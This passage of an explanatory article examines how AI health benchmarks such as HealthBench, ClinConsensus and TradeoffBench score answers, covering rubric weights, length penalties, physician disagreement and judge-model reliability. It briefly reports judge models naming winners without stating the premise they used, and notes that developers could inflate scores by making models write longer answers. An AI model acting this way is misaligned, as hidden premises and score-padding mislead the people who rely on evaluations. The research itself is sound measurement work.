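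Nine criteria earn 0%, ten earn 5%, twenty earn 52% and thirty earn 100%.

The threshold comes from physicians' performance. Doctors from leading Chinese hospitals wrote answers to 285 cases, and an independent group of physicians graded them against the rubrics. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, which the researchers rounded to 10. The median was 9, however, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have earned no credit. A short, correct answer may do badly on a list of 30 items. Zheng and colleagues describe the threshold as an anchor for coverage, not a universal standard of clinical safety.

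ClinConsensus also describes its score as conjunctive. Under a conjunctive rule, a candidate must satisfy several requirements together, and doing well on one can't make up for failing another. ClinConsensus is more lenient, since meeting any ten criteria is enough. An answer that meets 29 criteria but omits the emergency advice scores 95%. In HealthBench's hemophilia case, the same kind of omission lowered the score by 80 percentage points.

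The two benchmarks are therefore lenient about different failures. HealthBench gives a thin answer some credit if it includes the heavily weighted items. ClinConsensus gives that answer no credit, but a thorough answer loses little for lacking the most important item. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't capture how severe different errors are, and they leave weighted criteria and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

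The threshold also lowers models' scores considerably. Eleven leading models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but their thresholded scores ran from 17.8% to 32.9%. Most of this drop comes from the scoring formula, although Zheng and colleagues present it as a persistent gap in clinical coverage. A model that met exactly 52.1% of the criteria on every case would score about 32%, because the first nine criteria add nothing to the score.

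Some benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, require an agent to meet every criterion. PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed*, has 100 tasks in a simulated medical records system, with 670 checkpoints in all. A task counts as done only if all its checkpoints pass, so an agent that passed 90% of checkpoints, with its failures scattered at random, would complete only about half the tasks. CHI-Bench likewise requires a run to pass both its automatic checks and its rubric.

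Requiring an answer to meet every criterion may be right for a prescription, where the correct drug at the wrong dose can still harm the patient. It would be a poor rule for most conversations, because a HealthBench rubric can include items that are merely nice to have. A compromise is for someone to choose one or two compulsory criteria and let the rest trade off against each other. *InclusionMed*'s own test of diagnostic reasoning gives credit only when the main diagnosis is correct and the answer makes no unsupported diagnostic claims.

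### What length costs

Adding up points also favors long replies, so OpenAI now applies HealthBench Professional's length correction to the original HealthBench and its subsets too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety and testing document for a model released that September, says that extra length can carry valuable information, but that unnecessarily long replies are less useful to patients and clinicians, and that a developer could raise a model's score simply by making it write more.

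The length penalty uses the same formula on each benchmark, but its size differs. Every 500 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score, out of 100, by 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. Shorter replies gain points at the same rate. The prompts given to the tested models don't include details of the penalty.

Adjusting for length lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on HealthBench Professional from 68.2 to 64.7, because its replies to clinicians averaged 3,185 characters. On the original HealthBench, where its replies averaged 1,760 characters, the adjustment raised its score from 56.9 to 58.3.

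The correction can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the first of the company's system cards to report adjusted scores, lists five models on HealthBench. Of these, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted score.

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Raw HealthBench score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
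| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-6 Astra scores about seven points lower than GPT-5.1 on this benchmark in raw terms, but about seven points higher once scores are adjusted for length. Whether the benchmark shows an improvement in OpenAI's health answers between the two models therefore depends on how much one thinks a longer answer should be penalized for the extra reading.

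OpenAI set its length adjustment without asking readers. It ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings, measured how scores rose with length, and fitted a straight line. This is a sensible way to find out how many points a model can gain by writing more, but it doesn't show how many of those points came from padding. If a model uses the extra length to add a useful warning, the adjustment also removes the average gain from that warning.

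The penalty for 500 characters is nearly twenty times as large on HealthBench Hard as on HealthBench Consensus, although they take the same time to read. It is based on how strongly each benchmark's criteria reward length, not on readers' patience. Still, the penalty adds weight to brevity, which the physicians' criteria undervalued. Only 8% of HealthBench's criteria concern communication quality, and OpenAI evidently decided that these weren't enough to limit the length of answers.

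The ranking of models depends on the number of points HealthBench takes off for each added character. The 2,000-character reference point doesn't affect it, because moving that point to 3,000 would raise every model's score by the same six points. The deduction for length can easily decide a close comparison. In the chest-tightness example with the reduced penalty, Answer A leads by about six points. At HealthBench's rate, it would lose that lead if it ran about 1,050 characters longer than Answer B, so a few extra paragraphs on other matters could place it below a reply with no emergency warning.

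*InclusionMed*, a paper from outside OpenAI, used OpenAI's length-adjusted HealthBench Professional score to compare 22 models from 11 families. OpenAI had estimated the length adjustment from its own models, and another company's model may gain more or less from extra length, or use it for better content.

### When a rubric has no weights

Published weights at least settle a conflict before the judge sees the answers. But many evaluations give a judge model two answers and a list of criteria, ask which answer is better overall, and don't specify how the criteria trade off. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) set out a formal test for whether such a rubric determines a winner, adapted from research on ranking options by several criteria. Under this test, a rubric determines a winner only if every permitted weighting favors the same answer.

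Write $x_k$ for the difference between the two answers on criterion $k$. In the simplest case it is $+1$ if the criterion favors Answer A, $-1$ if it favors Answer B and 0 if they are level. The weights $w_k$ can't be negative and must add up to 1, and $W$ is the set of all weightings that the rubric permits. Each weighting gives Answer A a lead of $\sum_k w_k x_k$, which is negative if Answer B is ahead. The smallest and largest possible leads form the utility interval:

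$$\left[\ \min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k,\ \ \max_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k\ \right].$$

The rubric supports Answer A if the whole interval lies above zero, and Answer B if the whole interval lies below zero. If the interval contains or touches zero, the rubric supports neither answer, and a judge that follows the rubric shouldn't name a winner.

Pan and colleagues illustrate this with the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and adds that walking is free and the bus faster for longer trips. Answer B makes one short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria, and two of the weightings it permits are these:

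| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Result | | | A wins, 0.70 to 0.30 | B wins, 0.70 to 0.30 |

The example also permits every weighting between these two, so the utility interval runs from -0.40 to +0.40. A new student comparing routes would probably prefer Answer A, and one who is already late would prefer Answer B. Grading the four criteria more carefully can't settle which answer is better, because their grades are already exact.

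An evaluator can settle a conflict between criteria by adding a premise, such as "this user wants one quick answer". Formally, this removes some weightings from $W$. It can create a winner where there was none, but it can never reverse an existing one, because an answer that wins under every weighting in $W$ also wins under those that remain.

The chest-tightness rubric works the same way without its weights. Answer A is better on the emergency warning, and Answer B is better on the questions and on avoiding false certainty, so the rubric supports neither. If a hospital declares that the emergency warning must carry at least 60% of the total weight, Answer A wins under every weighting that remains. That requirement is a value judgment that anyone can see and object to. HealthBench is the extreme case because it permits exactly one weighting. Its rubric therefore gives an official winner whenever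 two scores differ, even if the weights are wrong.

Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge names a winner that the rubric doesn't determine, without stating the extra premise it used. The term describes only the verdict, not how the model reached it.

### TradeoffBench

To find out how often judge models do this, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench from simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. A program can check whether each answer meets five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers correctly say that 66 is larger than 11. One includes both supporting facts the rubric requires but goes over the word limit, while the other is short but omits a fact.

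In the main test, judges received only a list showing which answer each criterion favored, without the answers themselves, and had to apply a strict rule. An answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the criteria conflict, the judge must reply that the case is undetermined. The instructions explicitly forbade inventing weights or priorities or going with the majority of criteria.

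Six open-weight models, run without step-by-step reasoning, judged all 2,566 clear wins and all 289 exact ties correctly. But Mistral-Small-24B still named a winner in 9% of the 1,345 conflicts, GLM-4-9B in 81%, and the other four models in between 10% and 26%.

Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels of the two answers to test whether the models would still choose the same answers. Across the six models, 577 choices favored the same answer both times, and all 577 went to the answer that won on more criteria, even though the instructions forbade deciding that way. These choices suggest a hidden majority rule, but they make up only about a quarter of the 2,233 unsupported choices the models made in the original order. Many of the rest depended on position. In 766 of the conflicts, GLM-4-9B picked the same label before and after the swap, and so chose a different answer each time.

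Majority voting gives every criterion equal weight, which can make it look neutral. On TradeoffBench, though, it would prefer a wrong answer to a right one if the wrong answer were shorter and contained the required word. It also lets the rubric author double a concern's vote by splitting it into two criteria. ClinConsensus's equal weights have the same weakness, although Zheng and colleagues state the weights openly.

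Reasoning nearly eliminated the rule-breaking. Pan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning turned on, using every pattern of five criteria, and the models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. The models also got every clear win and tie right, so they weren't simply declining to decide. An evaluator who states a rule and supplies correct verdicts on the criteria can now expect a reasoning model to follow the rule. Since the rule takes only a few lines of code, leaving that step to a program, as HealthBench does, would use less compute and be safer still.

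The harder problem arises when the instructions contain no rule for settling conflicts. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders, for a total of 400 presentations. With the strict rule in its instructions, the model never named a winner. Without any rule for trade-offs, it named one in 176 presentations, even though its own verdicts on the five criteria showed a conflict every time. It stated the premise it was relying on in 57 of those 176 but not in the other 119, which were 29.8% of all presentations.

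Pan and colleagues point out a flaw in the comparison. The instructions with the rule asked only for a verdict, while the other version also asked for the criterion scores, so the rule wasn't the only difference between them. But the 29.8% doesn't depend on the comparison, and it comes from a much stronger judge than the six in the first test.

Some of these unexplained choices were probably sensible. If one answer has the right number and the other has the required word, almost anyone would pick the one with the right number. Pan and colleagues tried a modest ordering in which correctness counts at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as each of the other three criteria. It settled 496 of the 1,345 conflicts and left 849 open. A judge asked for a winner may reasonably pick one, but it could add a clause saying that it put completeness before brevity. Without that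 clause, a reader can't tell whether the choice rested on a sensible premise or on the order in which the answers appeared.

The test is artificial in other ways too. A generator produces its conflicts, so we can infer little from their frequency about how often conflicts arise in real evaluations. The formal model assumes that strength on one criterion can always make up for weakness on another, so a veto, such as "fail any reply that misses an emergency", needs a separate rule.

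### What a declared premise buys

A stated premise is open to criticism, but it may still not match what people want. To measure how well it matches, Pan and colleagues used scores from people instead of a judge model. The scores came from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people in the United States and Britain compared AI systems on four criteria: task performance; communication style; the flow of the interaction; and trust, ethics and safety. Participants then chose an overall winner.

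The strict rule, under which the winner must be no worse on any criterion, decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Where the person had an overall preference, the rule disagreed with it 0.9% of the time. Pan and colleagues then also assumed that each criterion carries between 20% and 40% of the weight. Under this assumption, three criteria that favor one option outweigh one that favors the other, because the three together carry at least 60%. If two criteria favor one option, one favors the other and the fourth is tied, the comparison stays undecided, because the two may carry only 40% together and the one may carry 40% by itself.

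The premise settled 756 more comparisons, about 2.5% of the total. The rule's result differed from the person's own choice in 3.9% of these. This error rate is more than four times the earlier rate but still low, which suggests that most of these people would accept the premise most of the time.

In one variation of the rule, Pan and colleagues gave safety special protection by letting its weight go as high as 55%, so the other three criteria together were no longer certain to outweigh it. The rule then gave no verdict on 238 comparisons in which safety conflicted with the other three. Their error counts show that participants had an overall preference in 225 of these comparisons and sided with safety in 14 of them, or 6%.

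People nearly always preferred the system that was better at everything else, which could be read as evidence either that the protection is unnecessary or that safety needs it. Many of the differences in trust and safety may have been slight, but the counts don't show their size. Data on what people chose also can't settle what they should be able to rely on, which a hospital has to consider when deciding whether to make emergency advice compulsory.

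### Using one person's scores for another

An evaluator who doesn't know which weights someone would accept can try to infer them from that person's past choices. Pan and colleagues tried this on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judge each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and then overall. For each person, they took up to four earlier conflicts, kept only the sets of weights that fitted the person's choices, and used those to decide later cases. This settled 110 more comparisons. In the 106 where the person had an overall preference, the inferred weights gave the wrong answer 16 times, an error rate of 15%, compared with 0.7% for the strict rule. Two of the 80 people had made choices that no fixed set of weights could explain.

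In the larger MultiPref experiment, Pan and colleagues applied the same strict rule to different people's scores. When they used a person's own scores on the three criteria, the result contradicted that person's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). When they used the average of the other three people's scores, it contradicted the choice in 780 (28.8%). Using a single other person's scores raised disagreement by about as much, so averaging didn't cause the increase.

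In both versions the rule was applied without error, and every winner was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. People differed on which answer was more helpful or more truthful. An evaluator who uses one person's scores to predict what another will prefer can follow the rubric exactly and still be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The 0.6% probably makes the first version look better than it is. People who have already decided that they like an answer may rate it higher on every criterion, which would make their scores agree with their overall choice almost automatically. The 28.8% doesn't show that anyone was mistaken, since it measures agreement with one person and MultiPref has no independent record of which answer was better.

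A judge model's scores also stand in for people's scores. Pan and colleagues picked out 23 MultiPref pairs in which all four people agreed that the criteria conflicted, and gave them to GPT-6.1 Sol in both orders with the strict rule. In 16 of 45 usable replies, the model named a winner without breaking the rule, because it had scored one answer at least as high as the other on every criterion. Its scores therefore gave it no trade-off to report, even though all four people had found one. Three smaller reasoning models did this more often, in 25 of 46, 35 of 46 and 25 of 29 usable replies.

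None of these rates applies directly to HealthBench. "More helpful" is a broad criterion, while many of HealthBench's are narrow enough that two readers should usually agree on them. Almost anyone can check whether a reply mentions calling an ambulance. It is harder to judge whether the reply does so early and clearly enough, and physicians may often disagree about that.

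## What happens when experts disagree

When OpenAI tested HealthBench's judge model, it measured how often physicians disagree. Physicians and the judge each marked whether answers met consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas, who reanalyzed the results, report that pairs of physicians agreed 55% to 75% of the time and that the judge agreed with physicians about as often. GPT-4.1, the judge OpenAI chose, reached a macro F1 of 0.709.

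The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 34 consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas call one answer paired with one criterion a "case". Of the 29,511 cases, 94% have exactly two physician graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

### Checking the judge against physicians

Macro F1 is a stricter measure than the share of matching verdicts. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of their judgments, so a judge that always answered "met" would match them 77% of the time without reading anything. Macro F1 gives each of the two verdicts its own score and averages them. For a verdict $c$, let $TP_c$ be the number of times judge and physician both gave it, $FP_c$ the number of times only the judge did, and $FN_c$ the number of times only the physician did. Then

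$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro } F1 = \frac{F1_{\text{met}} + F1_{\text{not met}}}{2}.$$

The judge that always answers "met" gets 0.87 on one verdict and 0 on the other, for a macro F1 of about 0.44.

The range of 55% to 75% is probably also macro F1. A 22.5% disagreement rate between physicians gives a macro F1 of about 0.68, which is within that range, while the raw agreement rate of 77.5% is above it. Measured by macro F1, GPT-4.1 agreed with a physician about as well as another physician did.

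Disagreement among physicians caps the judge's score, because no verdict can match two physicians who disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 is therefore weak evidence against it, but the cap is well above 0.709. A judge that followed the physicians whenever they agreed and guessed at random when they didn't would match 89% of individual verdicts and score about 0.84, so GPT-4.1 must also have contradicted physicians on cases where they agreed with each other.

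Some newer judges appear to do better than physicians. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians grade an answer to nearly every one. The two agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria they both graded, with an F1 of 0.756. All nine judge setups had higher F1 scores, from 0.795 to 0.851.

However, the comparison is unfair to the physicians. The judges' scores measure agreement with a reference that the research team settled after reviewing the physicians' disagreements, while the physicians' score measures agreement with each other. Two physicians who each match a reference 86% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree with each other only about 76% of the time. So the individual physicians may well have matched the reference as closely as the best judge.

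*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a fairer method. It compares each of three senior physicians with a reference based on the other two, and tests whether the judge does about as well. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with ten physicians. Pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.612, but physicians compared with the consensus of their colleagues reached 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694. Graders had less to disagree about than in HealthBench, because they were grading short answers to exam-style questions and had a reference answer.

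### What goes with disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to divide the variation in the physicians' verdicts into three parts.

| Source | Share of variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

The physician's share is small because few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

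The 81.8% includes differences between cases, not only disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the case. Suppose one reply tells the user to call an ambulance and another doesn't, and both physicians mark the criterion as met for the first reply and not met for the second. They agree completely, yet the difference between the two replies counts toward the remainder.

By a rough estimate from the published figures, about 60 of the remainder's 81.8 percentage points are disagreement over the same answer, and the other 22 or so are real differences between answers. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, two conflicting verdicts have a variance of 0.5 and two matching ones have none. Verdicts conflict in 22.5% of cases, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11, which is 62% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the physician's 2.4% leaves about 60%.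 Disagreement is still the largest part, but treating the whole remainder as disagreement overstates it by about a third.

When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician have a separate standard for each criterion, the criterion's own share fell by half. Physicians therefore seem to differ more in how they apply particular criteria than in overall strictness.

The clearest pattern concerns missing information. In a separate process, physicians had labeled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The labels distinguished information gaps, such as missing context or ambiguous phrasing, which the user could clear up, from true medical uncertainty, which remains even when the user has told the whole story.

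| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | baseline |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement are the chance that physicians disagree divided by the chance that they agree. They are about 0.39 when information is missing and about 0.15 when there is no uncertainty, which gives an odds ratio of 2.55.

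One plausible explanation is that physicians can agree on how to handle a question medicine hasn't settled, since the uncertainty belongs in a good answer. But when the user leaves out a detail, each physician has to guess what it is. One who reads the "48" in "heavy bleed 48" as hours will look for different advice than one who reads it as the user's age.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling such gaps could reduce disagreement. Nobody has tested this by adding the missing facts and asking physicians to grade again. Incomplete questions may also be graded on different criteria, such as whether the answer asked for more information. Criteria on seeking context produced the most disagreement of any group, at 30%. The kind of uncertainty in a conversation also explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Patients do leave things out, so a benchmark without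 gaps would be easier to grade but less like real conversations.

The wording of the criteria mattered even less. Physicians disagreed somewhat more on the more normative criteria, but wording and length together explained about 1% of the variation. This is weak evidence that values play little part, because there were only 34 criteria and the language models had classed about 70% of them as normative. The models also agreed only moderately on these classifications. Grading a criterion that sounds factual can also require a value judgment, such as how prominent a warning must be to count.

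### Same verdict, different reasons

Agreement rates measure how often graders reach the same verdict, but graders can do so for unrelated reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three judge models decide whether answers to patients' questions were complete, then compared the judges' explanations with clinicians' notes or criteria. In one example, a clinician and a judge both called an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy incomplete. The clinician found that it lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's explanation listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and the lack of any mention of conditions such as preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) that make lifting unsafe.

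| Shared verdict | Comparisons | Same reason | Partial overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 8,725 | 24.6% | 45.2% | 30.2% |
| Complete | 6,211 | 49.4% | 1.3% | 49.3% |

The second row is less worrying than it looks. If the clinician found nothing missing and the judge mentioned a small gap, the pair counted as having no overlap, even though both thought the answer was good enough.

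The first row has its own problems. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also decided whether the reasons matched, guided by examples that two of the researchers had labeled. For the HealthBench answers, the "clinician" verdict came from GPT-4.1, which checked a reference answer against the physicians' criteria. The judges also had only a 49% to 66% chance of ranking a complete answer above an incomplete one, where guessing gives 50%, so many of the shared verdicts were bound to be coincidences.

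DeLucia and colleagues also didn't measure how often two clinicians name the same omission. Clinicians asked what is missing from an answer might produce quite different lists, so it is hard to say whether 24.6% is low.

HealthBench limits this problem by giving the judge one criterion at a time, which largely determines what the judge should check. The problem is worse for anyone who uses a judge's explanations to improve answers. A system that rewrote the pregnancy answer based on the judge's explanation would add a paragraph on preeclampsia and still not mention the falling weights.

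### Noise or a difference in values

Suppose a reply to the person with chest tightness says to see a doctor today and to call an ambulance if it gets worse. One physician marks the criterion "says when to seek emergency care" as met, and another marks it not met. The second physician may have skimmed the reply. Or they may believe that anyone with new chest tightness should go to the hospital now, while the first thinks this would send too many healthy people there. The HealthBench data would contain the same two verdicts whichever explanation was right.

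If most disagreement comes from skimming and other slips, averaging is the remedy. Three physicians who are each right 86% of the time, and whose slips are unrelated, will reach the right majority verdict about 95% of the time. In one study, pathologists who reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas, who cite the study, think such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder in HealthBench, but this is a guess, because no physician there graded the same case twice.

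When physicians disagree about what matters, averaging their judgments hides the minority's standard. OpenAI listed risk tolerance and perceived severity among the causes of disagreement, along with ambiguous criteria and differences in specialty. Where physicians practice may matter too. If seven of ten physicians accept the chest-tightness reply and three would send the person to the hospital, the majority verdict is "met", and the score doesn't show that some physicians supported a more cautious standard. Adding more physicians would only make that verdict look more certain.

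*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin et al., 2026) offers some evidence for this second reading. Five emergency physicians per case decided how soon a person should seek care, from staying at home to going to the emergency department at once. They remained divided on 217 of 667 cases. For 20 of the most divided, GPT-5.4 described the source of the disagreement and chose an answer, and another physician reviewed its work. The reviewer gave every description at least 4 out of 5, but agreed with GPT-5.4's choice in only 10 cases and with the panel's middle answer in 6. Carelessness doesn't easily explain this, because the reviewer recognized the question and still answered it differently. However, there was only one reviewer, and the 20 cases were extreme.

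The simplest values explanation, that cautious physicians disagree with bold ones, fits the evidence badly. *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department* (Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues, 2024) linked a survey of 691 emergency clinicians in Massachusetts to 392,676 patient visits. A quarter of the clinicians admitted at most 36% of their patients, and another quarter admitted at least 48%. Those who reported more tolerance for risk admitted slightly fewer patients than expected, but the correlation was only -0.09, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation. Three other scales, including one on fear of malpractice, had no significant association with admissions.

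But the survey asked about general attitudes, and a physician who is relaxed about pneumonia can be anxious about fainting. In the Massachusetts study, clinicians who admitted unusually many patients with one condition often didn't admit unusually many with another. HealthBench's physicians likewise differed more in how they judged particular criteria than in how strict they were overall. Differences in training or in views about which mistakes are worst could produce this pattern.

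The format of the question can also make graders appear to disagree when they don't. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that a grader who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to pick one. Two physicians who both think the chest-tightness reply is borderline might therefore give opposite verdicts. Guerdan and colleagues would let graders mark every verdict they consider reasonable. When they tested five commercial models on rating toxic comments, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

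Asking physicians to grade some cases twice would separate slips from settled opinions, and asking for their reasons would help sort the opinions. But experts can't always state the standards they use. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model imitate nine experts who rated business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine. The method may have handled the extra text badly, but Lin and colleagues also suspect that some of the experts' judgment was tacit, or that the experts had rationalized their scores afterward.

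Averaging physicians' grades is a reasonable default for narrow criteria, such as whether a reply mentions fluid resuscitation, because these have a correct answer. Whether a warning is urgent enough calls for judgment, so a benchmark would do better to publish how the physicians divided. HealthBench has two graders per case, which is enough to show that they disagreed but not which side most physicians would take.

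### One judge in place of many physicians

GPT-4.1 is a useful judge because it can grade every answer in the benchmark and, on the 34 consensus criteria, it disagrees with physicians about as much as they disagree with each other. The criteria written for single conversations are often more concrete, so GPT-4.1 may do better on them, but OpenAI didn't check those grades against physicians' grades.

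Checking whether a model judge agrees with physicians also doesn't test the criteria themselves. While adapting HealthBench for Japan, Hisada and colleagues found rubrics that contradicted themselves because several physicians had written them and nobody had reconciled the parts. One rubric awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for the same thing. A judge could agree perfectly with physicians that an answer met both criteria, and the score would still be meaningless.

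A judge that agrees less with physicians also isn't necessarily worse. In the Japanese test, GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the most capable models tested, had the lowest agreement, and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, had the highest. GPT-6.1 Sol may have misread the criteria, noticed things the physicians missed, or applied a stricter standard, and the agreement score alone can't show which.

Judge models also seldom decline to grade an answer. The physicians in the German study could decline when an answer was outside their expertise, and did so more often as questions got harder. Philipp and colleagues report that seven of the nine judge models declined in about 0.5% of evaluations or fewer.

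A single judge also applies the same bias to every answer, whereas cautious and lenient verdicts from 186 physicians partly cancel out. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and asked whether models' replies showed suitable caution. Two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70% of the same 50 replies. Four judge models accepted between 66% and 84%. The sample is small, and some of the shortened messages could still be answered safely, which may excuse some of the leniency. But a benchmark using the most lenient judge would report unsafe overconfidence in 16% of replies, while the stricter clinician found it in 48%.

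## How judge models interpret and depart from the criteria

Replacing a strict judge with a lenient one changes what a benchmark measures, even if nobody edits the rubric. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat a rubric and the judge model that applies it as one measuring instrument. Write $J$ for the judge, $r$ for the rubric, $p$ for the user's prompt and $x$ for the reply. The score is then

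$$M_{J,r}(p,x) = J(p,x;r).$$

They give the example of a shop that takes back electronics within 30 days and a reply that promises the customer 60. If the rubric covers only whether the answer is helpful, factual and clear, a judge may give this reply a high score because it reads well. A criterion that required the judge to compare the reply with the shop's policy would probably catch the mistake.

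Their main experiments hold the judge fixed and change the rubric. It is an inference that changing the judge under a fixed rubric also changes the scores, but some of their measurements support it. They took general-purpose rubrics from six methods and had three judge models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba, apply each one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judges' agreement averaged 0.58 under the best of the six. Each judge also gave somewhat different scores when the researchers reworded the criteria without changing their meaning, and the correlation between its scores before and after was 0.70 at best. These rubrics have to suit any prompt, so their criteria are much broader than one like "mentions fluid resuscitation". Narrower criteria should leave judges less room to differ.

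### Vague terms in a test of political bias

OpenAI's test for political bias in ChatGPT gives its judge model wide discretion. The company's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the principle that ChatGPT shouldn't lean in any political direction, because people can use it to learn and explore ideas only if they trust it to be objective. OpenAI spent months turning that principle into something it could measure.

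Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* describes a test in which OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on roughly 100 topics, wording each topic from five ideological perspectives. A judge model scored the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming the user with charged language, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without good reason.

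OpenAI found that its models were nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models, according to the summary in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of real-world replies showed signs of political bias. Both numbers depend on what the judge model counted as bias.

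Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out how much OpenAI's rubric leaves the judge to decide. The rubric relies on terms such as "objectivity", "legitimate viewpoints", "valid justification" and "appropriate coverage", which political traditions understand differently. A viewpoint might be legitimate because many citizens hold it, because the evidence supports it, or because it respects other people's rights. A popular belief about crime that the statistics contradict is legitimate in the first sense but not the second. The judge has to use some reading to produce a score, and readers can't tell from the score which one it used.

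In what has been called "ambiguity collapse," a term has several reasonable meanings and a model settles on one without the argument people would normally have about it. A rubric can reduce the problem by defining its terms, but a defined term can still have borderline cases. If OpenAI defined a legitimate viewpoint as one that a substantial part of the public holds, the judge would still have to decide whether 8% is substantial.

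OpenAI describes political bias as an open research problem, which Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* takes to mean that the industry has no agreed definition. At least one rival definition, in Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), drops objectivity as too incoherent a concept to be useful. Stray proposes that an answer on a controversial topic is neutral if as many people as possible on each side would say it fairly includes their perspective, and if the same percentage of each side approves.

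The same reply can meet one definition and fail the other. Suppose a reply spends two paragraphs on the case for a wealth tax and one on the case against, and 70% of each side still considers it fair. It has the equal approval Stray requires, but a judge model checking for uneven coverage could mark it down. Stray's definition also lets the people who disagree, rather than the judge model, decide whether a reply is fair, although somebody still has to decide what the sides are and who belongs to them.

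Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer an argument rather than a measurement, and they accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful. Human graders do the same, and the physicians who graded HealthBench answers must have had different ideas of what "early and clearly" means. But there were 186 of them, and anyone can study their disagreements in the data. A single judge model applies its own reading to every reply without anyone having to defend it.

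Using several judges can reveal the problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a panel of judge models applied the rules in Anthropic's constitution, the company's written principles for its models. The judges disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of scenarios. The researchers who ran the experiment treated such disagreement as a fault and tried to remove it by refining the rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement correctly showed that the rule leaves a moral choice open. They would be more worried if every judge had agreed, because the shared reading would then look like the only one.

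That worry seems justified for "humanity's benefit" but much less so for most of HealthBench. If five judges agree that a reply never mentions an ambulance, they are probably right.

### Do judges have political or cultural leanings?

The most direct evidence on politics comes from Anthropic's test of whether a model treats politically opposed requests even-handedly, which Claude models normally grade. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded replies to 250 of the prompts. The two graders' results differed most for Meta's Llama 4, so Anthropic's staff read its replies. They found that GPT-5 had sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

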